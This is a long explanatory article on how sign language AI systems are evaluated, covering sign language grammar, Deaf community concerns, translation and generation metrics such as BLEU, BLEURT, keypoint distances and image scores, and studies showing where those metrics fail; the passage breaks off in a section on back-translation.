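# Evaluating sign language AI with Deaf communities

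## Signed languages and the AI systems built for them

Sign languages are natural languages that people produce with the hands, face and upper body and perceive by sight. The World Federation of the Deaf's *Frequently asked questions* gives figures of more than 200 national sign languages and more than 70 million deaf people in signing communities. Each language has its own grammar, and none is a coded form of speech. American Sign Language (ASL) and British Sign Language (BSL) are separate languages, although both are used in English-speaking countries. Americans who know ASL may not understand BSL, according to NIDCD, the US government's institute for research on deafness. Many writers capitalise "Deaf" for people who belong to a signing community and share its culture, and use "deaf" for hearing status.

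Computer scientists have worked since the 1980s on systems that turn signing into text or text into signing. Progress sped up after 2018, when researchers began training neural networks to translate signed video directly into sentences. In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *Putting sign language AI into users’ hands* announced a phone feature that types English while the user signs American Sign Language. Most researchers score such systems with measures from spoken-language translation. *Machine Translation for Sign Languages* (Mercanoglu Sincan, Pelykh and colleagues, 2026), a review by hearing and deaf researchers at the University of Surrey, concludes that these measures show whether an output matches a reference translation, but not whether a deaf user would understand or accept it.

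### Hands, face and space

Signers can convey information with their hands, eyebrows, mouth, head and torso at the same time, while speakers produce words one after another. Sign language grammar uses all of these parts of the body. Linguists call signals from the hands manual signals, and those from the face, head and torso non-manual signals.

Linguists write each sign as a capitalised word, called a gloss, so YOU LIKE FISH stands for three ASL signs in that order. With a neutral face, the signs make a statement, but if the signer keeps the eyebrows raised throughout, they mean "Do you like fish?" Walker, Singleton and Shield (2025) explain in *A Case Study of a Deaf Autistic Adolescent’s Affective and Linguistic Expressions* that furrowed brows turn MIDDLE NAME YOU into "What is your middle name?", with no sign for "what". A headshake marks negation, with or without a sign for "not", and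 shifting the body between TEA and COFFEE means "or". In *Discriminant Features and Temporal Structure of Nonmanuals in American Sign Language*, brow movements identified yes/no questions with more than 92 per cent accuracy. But raised brows also mark conditionals and topics, so a viewer has to read them together with the rest of the sentence.

Signers use space in many of the ways English speakers use pronouns. A signer places a person or thing at a point in the air and later refers to it by pointing there, and some verbs change their movement to agree with those points. Tanzer, Shengelia and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering Sentence-Level Sign Language Translation*, also describe the ASL classifier for vehicles, a handshape with the thumb, index and middle fingers extended and the thumb pointing up. Swerving it from side to side shows a car on a winding road, repeating it across space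 shows a packed car park, and slamming it into another surface shows a crash. Such classifier constructions have no dictionary entry because the signer composes them on the spot, and their meaning also depends on context. In one instructional video about aircraft, a fist moving back and forth represents a hand on a joystick and the signer's forearm represents a wing, which a viewer can know only from what came before.

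For names and terms with no settled sign, signers often fingerspell, giving each letter its own handshape. They spell a word clearly the first time and then speed up. Tanzer and colleagues show a signer who spells "basil" fairly carefully at first and later blurs the letters together, several at once and out of order. Someone who saw only the second version might not recognise the word. A signer may also fingerspell a person's name once alongside that person's name sign, and use only the name sign after that.

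Ordinary dictionary signs may make up less than 60 per cent of signed discourse, according to research that Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues cite. Software with a fixed vocabulary of signs, however large, misses much of the rest.

### Variation, and the written language as a second language

Signing varies a good deal within one country. ASL has regional vocabulary and accents, and people in the United States and Canada also sign along a spectrum from ASL to Manually Coded English, which puts English word by word into ASL signs. Conceptually accurate signed English falls somewhere between the two. Tanzer and colleagues treat all of this as variation that a translation system should handle.

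Black ASL took shape in the American South, where deaf Black children had to attend separate schools under segregation. In *The Black ASL Project*, McCaskill, Lucas and Hill found that Black signers there were more likely than white signers to use the two-handed form of DON'T-KNOW and to make TEACHER at the forehead instead of lower down. The Black signers also used a larger signing space, mouthed fewer English words, and borrowed signs such as TRIPPIN' from African American English. In the number of hands used and the height of signs, they kept closer to the forms in ASL dictionaries, which the researchers attributed to fluent deaf teachers and to schools that did not insist on speech.

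Being closer to dictionary forms has not given Black ASL more prestige. McCaskill (2025), in *Why Black American Sign Language (BASL) Matters*, says that some people criticise Black interpreters for signing "big". An evaluator with the same attitude would mark down a system for signing that Black Deaf viewers find clear. A system trained on little Black ASL may also misread it, and such gaps in training data are common.

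Signers also differ in when they learned to sign. Nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, according to NIDCD, and most of those parents do not sign when the child is born. Tanzer and colleagues cite estimates that fewer than 6 per cent of deaf children in the United States, and fewer than 2 per cent worldwide, encounter a sign language in early childhood. Many people therefore learn to sign from deaf friends, at school or later, so fluency varies even among Deaf people who sign every day.

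The same history helps explain why written English is a second language for many Deaf Americans. ASL has no written form, and English spelling does not encode it. *Sign Language Ability in Young Deaf Signers Predicts Comprehension of Written Sentences* explains that a deaf child learning to read English is learning a foreign language without hearing its sounds. Caldwell-Harris and Hoffmeister (2022), in *Learning a second language via print*, compare the task to learning Latin from books. This can work, but the child needs a fluent first language in which a teacher can explain what the words mean, and some deaf children with hearing parents reach school without any fully developed language. Children who sign well begin by matching printed words to signs, but they can stall when English grammar differs from ASL grammar. Many deaf people still become skilled readers.

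Testing a system with a questionnaire in written English therefore partly measures the respondents' English. After early feedback on their international survey of opinions on sign language technology, Atwell, Bragg and colleagues (2025, *Nothing about us without us*) rewrote the consent form in simpler language for people less comfortable with text. Text output raises a similar problem, since a Deaf person who signs to a phone may not be able to tell whether the English on the screen is quite what they meant.

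### What the systems do

The research literature separates four tasks.

| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated sign recognition | A clip of one sign | One gloss |
| Continuous sign recognition | Unbroken signing | A sequence of glosses |
| Sign-to-text translation | Unbroken signing | A sentence in a written language |
| Sign generation | Text or glosses | Signing, by an avatar or in synthetic video |

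Publicity often confuses sign language recognition with translation. Recognition transcribes the signs a person made, while translation requires working out what the person meant. A program that can identify an isolated sign from a vocabulary of 2,000 can be useful, for example for looking up a sign, but it cannot follow a conversation.

Early translation systems went through glosses for a practical reason. Translating video directly was out of reach, whereas glosses are text, and researchers already had good tools for translating one text into another. The following example comes from Müller, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses*, and the language is Swiss German Sign Language. A signer produces a sentence on video. A recognition model, the first stage, labels the signs in order:

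KINDER FREUEN WARUM FERIEN NÄHER-KOMMEN (CHILDREN REJOICE WHY HOLIDAYS APPROACHING)

The second stage is an ordinary text translation model that receives only those five labels, not the video. It has to turn them into the German for "The children are happy because the holidays are approaching."

WHY is difficult to translate here because it doesn't mark a question and has to become "because". ASL has a similar device, in which ME TIRED WHY? STUDY ALL-NIGHT means roughly "I'm tired because I've been studying all night", and the signer must raise their eyebrows. Glosses like those above don't record eyebrow movements, so the translation model must rely on word order and similar sentences in its training data. This will often work, but information the first stage leaves out is, as Müller and colleagues put it, irrecoverable. Of the 14 gloss translation papers they reviewed, eight did not discuss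 such limits adequately.

Expert linguists also have to write glosses by hand, which is slow and keeps the datasets small. There is no universal standard for glosses. *Machine Translation from Signed to Spoken Languages* (2022) gives "car-crosses-bridge" as one possible gloss for a whole classifier construction, and notes that two annotators working on the same collection may label things differently. Signers generally do not read or write glosses, so a system that produces only glosses is of little direct use to a Deaf person.

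Newer systems skip the glosses. Many work from pose keypoints rather than the raw picture. These are the coordinates of points on the body, hands and face, which a separate program locates in each frame. In the phone feature that Google announced, this program runs on the phone, which sends only the coordinates to a server. There, a model named SL2T converts the sequence of coordinates directly into English.

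One of Google DeepMind's sample sentences describes a feathered, warm-blooded bird of prey that people believed had walked upright on two legs, with claws like a velociraptor's. A signer translated it into ASL, and SL2T produced fluent English about a warm-blooded, feathered creature that walks on two legs and "eats grey". The model misread the fingerspelled word "prey" and omitted the claws, which the signer had shown with a classifier. A reader who had not seen the original would have no reason to suspect that the claws were missing.

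Keypoints remove the background, the clothing and most of what makes a signer recognisable, which helps with privacy and stops a model from memorising how particular people look. They also limit what the model can learn, because if poor light or a sleeve hides a finger, it receives a wrong coordinate or none. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues write that most leading systems still do not treat facial expression, eyebrow position, head tilt or body posture as an explicit input. Translating without glosses makes it possible to use those signals, but the model has to learn how.

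Sign generation systems turn text into signing. Older ones translated the text into glosses and joined recorded movements for each gloss, which made the signing jerky, with no natural transitions. Current ones generate the motion itself, sometimes without glosses, and can render it as a realistic human figure. If the generated signer's eyebrows don't move, a question can become a statement even when the hand movements are correct.

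### Who builds the systems, who uses them and who judges them

Researchers who knew little about sign languages or Deaf culture have led many of these projects. When Atwell and colleagues asked 42 people on several continents what worried them about the technology, the two most common answers, with 28 votes each, were that hearing people would make money from it and that few deaf people were leading or contributing. Among the 21 Deaf respondents, 81 per cent chose the first and 71 per cent the second. These percentages are rough because the sample was small and was reached online with a written questionnaire. Atwell and colleagues state that they are all hearing.

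Training data often comes from people who are not Deaf. In *ASL and AI tools*, the linguistics department at Gallaudet University, a university for deaf students in Washington, objects that developers collect online videos of ASL students' homework or of interpreters signing news briefings and treat them as samples of the language. The department wants developers to use video of deaf signers from varied communities, and people with a background as deaf signers to decide how to label the videos and how the system should behave.

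A sign-to-text system in a shop mainly serves the hearing employee who cannot sign. The same technology used for dictation serves a Deaf person who would rather sign than type. These uses need different tests because the employee cannot notice errors, while the Deaf user may notice some.

Computers do most of the scoring of sign language AI. Evaluation by people is the accepted gold standard, but it is expensive, and researchers have not agreed on who qualifies as an evaluator. Deaf signers, interpreters and linguists may apply different criteria, and Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues find no established standard even for how well an evaluator must sign.

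### Sign language gloves

Sensor gloves are the best-known product based on a misunderstanding of signed language. Researchers used them from around 1990, when cameras and software could not yet track hands well, and *Cripping AI* (2026) credits them as a real step forward in modelling signs. The problem was the claim that they could translate. In 2016 two University of Washington students built SignAloud, a pair of gloves. A caption in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM described them as prototypes that "translate the gestures of American Sign Language into spoken English".

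Sign language gloves record hand movements but not raised eyebrows, headshakes or shoulder turns, so they cannot distinguish the ASL signs LATE and NOT-YET, which differ only in facial expression. According to *Including Signed Languages in Natural Language Processing* (2021), such devices can at best identify fingerspelled letters or a very limited set of separate signs. Even if a glove recognized every sign perfectly, its output would still need to be translated, because a list of English labels in ASL order is not an English sentence.

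Many Deaf people also objected that the gloves put the effort on the signer. The signer wears the equipment so that a hearing person need not learn to sign, and the glove does not translate the hearing person's speech in return. Critics call this audism, the belief that people who hear, or who behave as hearing people do, are superior. *American Sign Language Recognition Using RF Sensing* (2020) likens wearing the gloves to having to wear a mask to speak to someone who uses a different spoken language. The research team, which included a culturally Deaf member, held a focus group with seven Deaf participants, who described gloves as inaccurate and invasive. Seven people cannot represent a community, but other researchers also report that Deaf people rejected the gloves meant to help them.

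## Translation scores and understanding of signing

To test a sign-to-text system, researchers usually take signed videos that already have written translations. The system translates each video, and a program scores the result by how closely it resembles the one existing translation, called the reference. The program does not use the video, so a system can score well without understanding much of the signing, and a good translation can score badly if its wording differs from the reference.

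The most common score, BLEU, dates from 2002. It starts from four precisions: the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference (p₁), and the same share for runs of two, three and four words (p₂, p₃ and p₄). It combines them in a geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product, and multiplies that by a brevity penalty (BP):

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BLEU's brevity penalty keeps a system from scoring highly by producing only a few safe words. The penalty is 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference. For a shorter output it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference in words and c is the length of the output. Researchers usually multiply the BLEU score by 100, and many call it "BLEU-4" because the longest word sequences it compares have four words.

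Suppose the reference is "The doctor did not change the dose today." One system outputs "The doctor did change the dose today" and another outputs "Today the doctor left the dose unchanged". Their scores, ignoring capital letters, are as follows.

| | "The doctor did change the dose today" | "Today the doctor left the dose unchanged" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words that match | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Runs of two | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
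| Runs of three | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Runs of four | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| BLEU | 51.5 | 0 |

The first output reverses what the doctor did, but scores 51.5 because it lacks only one word of the reference. The second is correct, but it scores zero because it shares no run of three words with the reference, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Many programs avoid this with smoothing, which replaces the zeros with small values. A common version would give the correct sentence about 17, a third of the wrong one's score. Researchers also normally pool the counts over a whole test set, so one sentence can't make the score zero, but the correct sentence still adds fewer matches than the wrong one.

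BLEURT, from 2020, uses a language model instead of counting matching words. Its developers trained the model partly on people's ratings of translations. It scores how close the output is in meaning to the reference, so it can give credit for a paraphrase. BLEURT and BLEU can disagree. *SONAR-SLT* (Hamidullah, Yazdani and colleagues, 2025) presents a system with a higher BLEURT and a lower BLEU than its predecessor. Like BLEU, BLEURT does not use the video.

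### What fluent signers score

A score is easier to interpret if we know what a competent person would get. Tanzer and colleagues believe they were the first to measure this under the conditions that a sign-to-text system faces, where it receives a clip of about one sentence without the rest of the recording. They used How2Sign, a dataset in which signers interpreted English instructional videos into ASL. Two of the paper's co-authors, both Deaf and fluent in ASL and English, translated 102 How2Sign clips and scored 19.8 BLEU and 56.6 BLEURT.

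In a third of the clips, the two signers missed key details that they understood after seeing the previous clip or the earlier captions. Nearly half of these failures involved a classifier whose referent was unclear, and about a quarter involved rapid fingerspelling. With all the extra context, BLEU rose only to 21.5 and BLEURT to 59.5, a small change given how much more the signers understood. The clips also cause a problem in training. Tanzer and colleagues point out that when a clip contains a name sign but doesn't explain it, the model learns to produce a name it could not have worked out from the video.

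The results also depended heavily on who was signing. The translators scored 5.2 BLEU on clips of one interpreter and 39.5 on clips of another. They had rated the first interpreter's ASL as the most natural of the five, at 1.93 out of 2, and the second's as the least natural, at 0.64. The second interpreter signed close to English word order, so translating almost sign by sign matched much of the reference. A system can therefore get a high BLEU score on such a dataset because the signing resembles English. The naturalness ratings come from only two people, who knew the purpose of the study, but the gap in BLEU is very large.

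Tanzer (2024) designed *FLEURS-ASL* to be a better test. Five Certified Deaf Interpreters, who are deaf or hard of hearing and hold a professional qualification, translated sentences from English Wikipedia into ASL, producing 1,749 signed sentences. They spent five to six hours preparing for each hour of recording, whereas the How2Sign signers had interpreted almost live. An earlier benchmark includes the same sentences in 200 written languages, so researchers can compare results for ASL with those for the other languages.

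A native Deaf signer then translated 40 of the clips back into English and scored 13.0 BLEU and 64.6 BLEURT. Tanzer judged these translations good and attributed the low BLEU score partly to the way wording naturally changes when a sentence is translated into ASL and back. The signer also made real errors, such as reading "6,500" as "2,500" because one finger hid another at that angle.

BLEU scores from different datasets are not comparable. Systems regularly score above 20 BLEU on German weather forecasts, higher than the native signer scored on FLEURS-ASL, but the forecasts constantly repeat the same phrases and the Wikipedia text in FLEURS-ASL doesn't. Even within FLEURS-ASL, the human score is only a loose guide because it comes from one person and 40 sentences. Google DeepMind reports 70 BLEURT for SL2T, above the signer's score. Tanzer warns that the Wikipedia text may be in the training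 data of language models, in which case a model might recall a sentence after recognising only part of the signing. FLEURS-ASL has no dialogue or cluttered backgrounds.

### Hiding the hands

Most research on translation scores uses two older datasets. Phoenix-2014T has 8,257 clips of German Sign Language from televised weather forecasts, signed by nine interpreters. CSL-Daily has 20,654 clips of Chinese Sign Language, in which ten signers produce everyday sentences. Both datasets are narrow. In Phoenix-2014T, for example, all but 59 of the 1,001 different words in the test translations also appear in the training translations, and 31 test translations appear there word for word.

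Ranum, Fish and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond BLEU*, tested whether BLEU scores on these datasets depend on the signing. They ran six published systems, five gloss-free and one also trained on glosses, on the normal test videos and on versions with the hands masked, the face masked, both masked, or the frames in random order. As a baseline, they replaced the visual information with random noise, and no system scored above 1.2 BLEU.

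On Phoenix-2014T, three of the six systems kept 80 to 83 per cent of their BLEU score with both hands masked. With the hands and face masked, the five gloss-free systems still scored 7.3 BLEU on average. That score, with most of the signing hidden, is larger than the 2.5-point gap between the best and worst of the six systems on unmasked videos.

Ranum and colleagues go too far when they describe the 7.3 points as what a system scores while reading none of the signing. The arms and shoulders remain visible in the masked videos, and the masks follow the outline of the hand, so some of the handshape may show. When the researchers used rectangular masks instead, scores fell by about another ten percent of the original score. The noise test also shows that the systems use the video, since they score almost nothing without it. The evidence better supports the researchers' more cautious conclusion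 that a gain of a point or two in BLEU is not by itself evidence that a system understands signing better.

Part of the explanation is grammatical. Ranum and colleagues divided each system's BLEU score among the words that contributed to it, and found that function words such as prepositions, articles and particles accounted for 37 per cent. Glosses contain very few of these words. The German test translations have 1,155 prepositions and similar words, and the corresponding glosses have 57. A language model can often supply a preposition from the words around it. When noise replaced the video, the systems still produced 69 to 78 per cent as many correct function words as before, but 7 to 16 per cent as many correct content words.

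The gloss comparison has a weakness because a signer can show that snow lies *on* a mountain through where they place the sign, and a gloss would not record this. Some of the 37 per cent may therefore reflect real spatial information. The noise result doesn't depend on glosses, and shows that much of this vocabulary is available without any signing.

Similarity to the training data also raises BLEU. Scores averaged 52.5 on the 31 test sentences that the systems had been trained on, compared with 21.4 on the rest.

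### Asking questions about the translation

Ranum and colleagues propose a four-step scoring method based on how teachers test language learners, by asking what someone said instead of checking the wording.

1. A language model reads the reference and lists its content, such as who acted, what happened, how many, where, when, and whether the sentence is negative.
2. The model writes multiple-choice questions about each item, with one right answer, four plausible wrong ones and "not stated".
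3. The model discards questions that it cannot answer from the reference, questions that it can answer without the reference, and questions with more than one right answer. About 40 per cent of the questions go.
4. The model receives only the system's translation and answers the remaining questions. The score is the percentage it gets right.

One reference translation in Phoenix-2014T means "then a few cloud fields come". One of the questions is how many cloud fields come, and the options are "many", "several", "a few", "one", "none" and "not stated".

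On undamaged videos, the two scores compare as follows.

| System | Phoenix-2014T: BLEU-4 | Phoenix-2014T: questions right | CSL-Daily: BLEU-4 | CSL-Daily: questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleStream (learned from glosses) | 23.5 | 65.5% | 28.2 | 61.6% |
| CiCo | 23.6 | 56.2% | 12.0 | 27.1% |
| Fla-LLM | 21.1 | 55.0% | 16.9 | 41.2% |
| SignCL | 22.7 | 53.8% | 10.9 | 21.2% |
| GFSLT | 22.2 | 53.5% | 10.9 | 22.7% |
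| C2RL | 21.2 | 52.6% | 7.0 | 11.6% |

On Phoenix-2014T, the five gloss-free systems are within 3.6 points of each other, and each score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the test does not distinguish them. SingleStream is 9.3 points ahead of the best of them, although it is second on BLEU. On CSL-Daily, SingleStream is far ahead on both scores, and all six systems are in the same order on both. The new score mostly changes the gaps between systems and hardly changes their order. The comparison includes only one gloss-supervised system, so it can't establish that glosses in general are what helps.

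The table uses Ranum and colleagues' own runs of the published models. The C2RL paper reported 21.6 BLEU on CSL-Daily, and the rerun gave 7.0.

When the researchers repeated the masking test with the question score, systems with the hands masked kept 64 to 80 per cent of their score on Phoenix-2014T but only 4 to 16 per cent on CSL-Daily. Ranum and colleagues suspect that the weather forecasts in Phoenix-2014T are too predictable. Alternatively, the interpreters' faces may carry much of the same information as their hands, for example through mouthed German words. Masking only the face left 62 to 70 per cent of the score on Phoenix-2014T, and masking both left 16 to 35 per cent, which would fit either explanation.

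The evidence that the question score measures meaning comes mainly from written languages. On sets of human translations that differ only in wording, it separated equivalent sentences from unrelated ones six to seven times more cleanly than BLEU. On subtitle pairs, its correlation with human ratings of similarity was 0.55, against 0.28 for BLEU. In tests with sentences that share most of their words, it ranked a true paraphrase above one with a different meaning 83 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for BLEU.

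In the last test, English sentences with a changed meaning still scored 55.7 per cent on the questions, because most of the details had stayed the same. The same would happen with the doctor's sentence. If the questions covered who acted, what the action concerned, when it happened and whether the dose changed, "The doctor did change the dose today" would score three out of four. An average over questions gives the day the same weight as whether the dose changed, which is what the patient needs to know.

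Human checking was limited and involved no signing. One judge read samples of the extracted content, 200 questions and their answer options, using English translations of the German and Chinese content, and found 96 per cent of the questions usable. The judge also answered 50 questions from the output of a gloss-free system and agreed with the language model on 46. On the other four, the judge chose "not stated" and the model picked an answer, so the automatic score is slightly too high. In one of these, the reference had snow falling down to middle elevations, and the model counted as correct a translation that put the snow above about 400 metres.

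Ranum and colleagues don't say whether the judge was Deaf or knew a sign language, and they report no Deaf judges at any stage. Since the judge saw only text, nobody checked whether the questions covered what a Deaf viewer would consider the signing's main point, or whether the signer had conveyed everything in the reference. On Phoenix-2014T, the references come from spoken forecasts that interpreters signed. If an interpreter left out a detail, a system that translated the signing faithfully would lose marks. The question score is a better measure than BLEU of whether the output preserves the reference, but nobody has tested how well it measures whether the output preserves the signing.

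*SLU-2K* (Testa, Baraldi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from 2,350 questions written about the same two datasets by a similar method. Two systems with nearly equal BLEU scores on Phoenix-2014T got 75.2 and 68.5 per cent right, and numbers were the weakest category. On CSL-Daily, the better system got 56.7 per cent. These percentages are not comparable with Ranum and colleagues' because the *SLU-2K* questions have no "not stated" option, so a translation that omits a fact can still be marked correct by luck. Twenty people checked a fifth of the questions, again by comparing them with written sentences.

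### Yes/no questions

A test can also target one feature of the signing at a time. *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs* (Karabüklü, Misra and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,275 ASL videos that linguists had already annotated in detail. Each video has two English sentences, one correct and one that differs from it in a single respect. For a video that asks "Are Jen and Joe married?", the wrong sentence is "Jen and Joe are married."

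The pairs cover nine phenomena:

- numbers
- fingerspelling
- classifiers
- conditionals
- question words
- negative sentences against positive ones
- positive sentences against negative ones
- yes/no questions against statements
- statements against yes/no questions

In this test, the researchers calculate the system's surprisal for each sentence, so the system doesn't have to translate anything. Surprisal is the average of −log p over the sentence's tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), where p is the probability that the model gives to a token, given the video and the previous tokens. A low surprisal means that the sentence is a likely translation according to the model. The model gets a pair right if the wrong sentence has the higher surprisal, and guessing would get 50 per cent of pairs right.

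SHuBERT+ByT5, a strong, publicly released ASL-to-English system, got 87 per cent of number pairs right, 78 per cent of fingerspelling pairs and 63 per cent of classifier pairs. It got 97 per cent of statements right, but only 4 per cent of yes/no questions where the signer marked the question with both the hands and raised eyebrows, and 9 per cent where only the face and head marked it.

The model scores 4 per cent on questions, where random guessing would score near 50 per cent, because it prefers the statement almost every time, whatever the signer does. This makes it right on statements and wrong on questions, so over all 300 pairs it is right about 52 per cent of the time, which is chance. Masking the eyes and eyebrows made no difference to its results on yes/no questions. Karabüklü and colleagues also retrained the system without the face, and it did about as badly, so the original had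 apparently learned little about this use of the eyebrows.

BLEURT scores don't show whether a system has recognized a question. The system's translations of yes/no questions marked only by the face and head averaged 52, about the same as its translations of statements, which averaged 51. The score reflects every difference between two sentences, and a missing question is a small difference when the names and verbs may be wrong too. In one case, the system translated "Why do you have to move out of San Diego?" as "Why do you think this is ASL?", which scored only 24 although the question word was right.

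The study covers one model and videos of four signers, and some of the groups are small. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide.

### Invented content

Translation systems increasingly use large language models to write their output, so it is fluent even when the system has recognised little of the signing. *Grounding or Guessing?* (Hamidullah, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) studies the resulting hallucinations, which it defines as content words that the signed video does not support.

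Their method compares the probability of each word with the real video, with no video, and with a video of a different sentence. If the word is almost as likely without the real video, the model probably took it from its knowledge of written German or Chinese. The researchers combine this comparison with measures of how much the model's internal state changes when they remove the video. This gives a reliability score for each word and then for the whole sentence, without a reference translation. A product could in principle use the score to warn a user that a sentence is doubtful.

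On Phoenix-2014T and CSL-Daily, the gloss-free system hallucinated more than the gloss-based one. In one test, the researchers forced both systems to begin a weather forecast with the German for "from the". The gloss-free system continued with rain or snow easing in the Alps from the afternoon, which was fluent but unrelated to the signing. The gloss-based system did not continue from the opening and instead produced a sentence about a low over the North Sea bringing snow, which was much closer to the reference. This fits SingleStream's lead in the question test, but each comparison includes only one gloss-based system, and both systems come from the same family of models.

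The detector's accuracy of up to 97 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers labelled a sentence as hallucinated if it contained even one unsupported word. Most sentences in these datasets probably meet that definition, so a detector that flagged every sentence would also do well. A fairer measure is how often the detector ranks a hallucinated sentence as riskier than one without hallucinations. The video-based score did so 80 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the system and dataset. The labels are also imperfect, since they closely tracked the share of output words that don't appear in the reference translation and so may have counted some legitimate synonyms as hallucinations.

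### General-purpose models

Companies now sell general models that accept video, and people try them on signing. In 2024, Tanzer gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro the 40 FLEURS-ASL clips that the native signer had translated. None scored above 0.4 BLEU. Two scored about 32 on BLEURT, so a model with no understanding of ASL can get about half of the human signer's 64.6. Tanzer's own small ASL system scored 37.2 on the benchmark, about five points higher. But the models received only one frame per second, and a signer can produce more than one sign in that time, so the results reflect the low frame rate as much as the models' ability.

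General models still did poorly in results published in 2026. Testa and colleagues found that Google's gemini-3-flash and a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, did no better than chance on their questions about German and Chinese signing. *CNSL-bench* (2026) found that general models performed far below humans on dictionary entries from Chinese National Sign Language. In *Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.4 BLEU on How2Sign without special training, while Uni-Sign, a specialised system, scored 14.9. The gap was much narrower on BLEURT, at 31 against 49, because fluent English unrelated to the video scores roughly 31. None of these tests included the strongest general models now available, so they don't show how much those models understand.

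## Automatic scores for generated signing

Generated signing has no written output to compare with a reference translation, but researchers usually have a recording of a person signing the same sentence. A program measures how far the generated body positions are from those in the recording, compares the images, or translates the signing back into text. Developers publish these scores as evidence that a new system is better than earlier ones. Jiang, Leong and colleagues (2025) reviewed recent work in *Meaningful Pose-Based Sign Language Evaluation* and found that nobody had formally checked the common scores against people's judgements.

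### Distance between keypoints

Most generators produce pose keypoints, and another program extracts the same keypoints from the recording. To compare one frame from each, the program measures how far every generated keypoint is from its counterpart and takes the average:

d(i, j) = (1/K) × Σₖ ‖gᵢₖ − rⱼₖ‖

Here gᵢₖ is the position of keypoint k in frame i of the generated signing, rⱼₖ is its position in frame j of the recording, and K is the number of keypoints.

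People sign at different speeds, so comparing frame 40 with frame 40 would often compare two different signs. An algorithm called dynamic time warping (DTW) pairs up the frames instead. It starts with the two first frames, ends with the two last ones and never goes backwards, but it can pair one frame with several if one signer was slower at that point. Of all the possible pairings, it chooses the one with the smallest total distance. The score is the average distance over the chosen pairs:

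DTW distance = (1/|P|) × Σ d(i, j), summed over all pairs (i, j) in P

P is the list of pairs, |P| is the number of pairs, and a lower score is better. *A Diffusion-Based Kinematics and Dynamics Model for 3D Sign Language Production* (2026) uses this definition. *Direct Translation between Sign Languages* (2026) adds up the distances without dividing by |P|, so a long sentence gets a worse score than a short one with the same error in each frame.

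Suppose a signer holds up an index finger for the ASL sign ONE, and the program uses 50 keypoints, 8 on the upper body and 21 on each hand. The hands are still, so time alignment doesn't affect the distance. One generator also raises the middle finger, which turns ONE into TWO and puts three points on that finger 6, 9 and 10 cm out of place. Another signs ONE correctly but holds both hands and wrists 3 cm lower than the signer, which moves 44 points. A third generator in the table leaves out a brow raise, which puts ten eyebrow points half a centimetre too low.

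| Difference from the recording | Sum over all keypoints | Average, 50 keypoints | Average with 68 face points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWO instead of ONE | 25 cm | 0.50 cm | 0.21 cm |
| Correct sign, hands 3 cm lower | 132 cm | 2.64 cm | 1.12 cm |
| No brow raise | 5 cm | 0 cm | 0.04 cm |

The lower hands, a harmless difference, add five times as much error as the wrong number. Scoring only the 42 hand points doesn't change the order, since the wrong number then adds 0.60 cm and the lower hands add 3 cm. The missing brow raise adds nothing if the keypoints leave out the face and almost nothing if they include it.

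The same calculation penalises legitimate variation. If the person in the recording used the two-handed form of DON'T-KNOW, a generator that produces the one-handed form is scored as having a whole hand in the wrong place. A left-handed signer's pose is far from a right-handed signer's in every frame. DTW also keeps the frames in order, so a correct translation with a different sign order matches the recording badly.

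Distances from different papers are rarely comparable. Jiang and colleagues list other choices that affect the result, such as which keypoints to include, whether to rescale every body to the same shoulder width, and what to do when the program fails to find a hand.

### Image and realism scores

Some systems produce video of a realistic person instead of bare keypoints, and researchers score these with measures from image processing. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the generated frame with a real one pixel by pixel:

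PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(M² / MSE)

PSNR is calculated from the average squared difference between the pixels of two images and the largest possible pixel value. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and texture, and LPIPS compares the features that a trained neural network extracts from each image. Higher is better for PSNR and SSIM, and lower is better for LPIPS. A finger covers very few pixels, so a wrong handshape barely affects PSNR, while a slightly different jumper or background can lower it a lot. Other measures, such as the Fréchet video distance, compare the overall statistics of a batch of generated videos with those of real ones. Natural-looking movement improves these scores, but they don't measure whether a video conveys its sentence.

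Lakhal and Bowden (2025), in *Diverse Signer Avatars with Manual and Non-Manual Feature Modelling for Sign Language Production*, compared image scores with signers' ratings. They tested systems that render a real signer's movements as a different person. Five native British Sign Language (BSL) interpreters watched six BSL sequences, each rendered by three systems, in random order. They rated each video out of 10 for how accurately it conveyed the intended message and how natural it looked.

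| System | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Rated accuracy | Rated realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PENet | 12.74 | 0.728 | 0.244 | 3.57 | 1.73 |
| AnimateAnyone | 18.40 | 0.802 | 0.168 | 2.43 | 2.33 |
| Lakhal and Bowden's new system | 22.71 | 0.864 | 0.114 | 5.47 | 4.07 |

AnimateAnyone beat PENet on all three image scores, but according to Lakhal and Bowden, all five interpreters found PENet more accurate. The interpreters found AnimateAnyone more realistic. For these two systems, the image scores gave the same ranking as the interpreters did for realism, but the opposite ranking for accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, AnimateAnyone's facial signals are missing and its hands do not make the intended sign.

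The study is small, and the interpreters saw only six sequences, while the image scores come from a large multilingual test set. The ratings also varied widely, with standard deviations of about 2 points. Lakhal and Bowden's new system ranked first on every measure, so the image scores misranked only the other two. Even that system averaged just over half marks for accuracy, which cannot be seen from its image scores.

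*SignGPT* (2026), a system that answers signed questions in ASL, shows a similar gap between movement and meaning. Human raters gave it 4.35 out of 5 for smooth motion and 3.67 for whether its replies made sense as answers.

### Back-translation

A back-translation score does deal with meaning. *SignVerse-2M* (2026), which introduces a collection of two million signing clips, describes a typical procedure:

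1. The generator turns a written sentence into a sequence of poses.
2. A separate sign-to-text model translates the poses into text.
3. A program compares the recovered text with the original sentence, using BLEU and similar scores.

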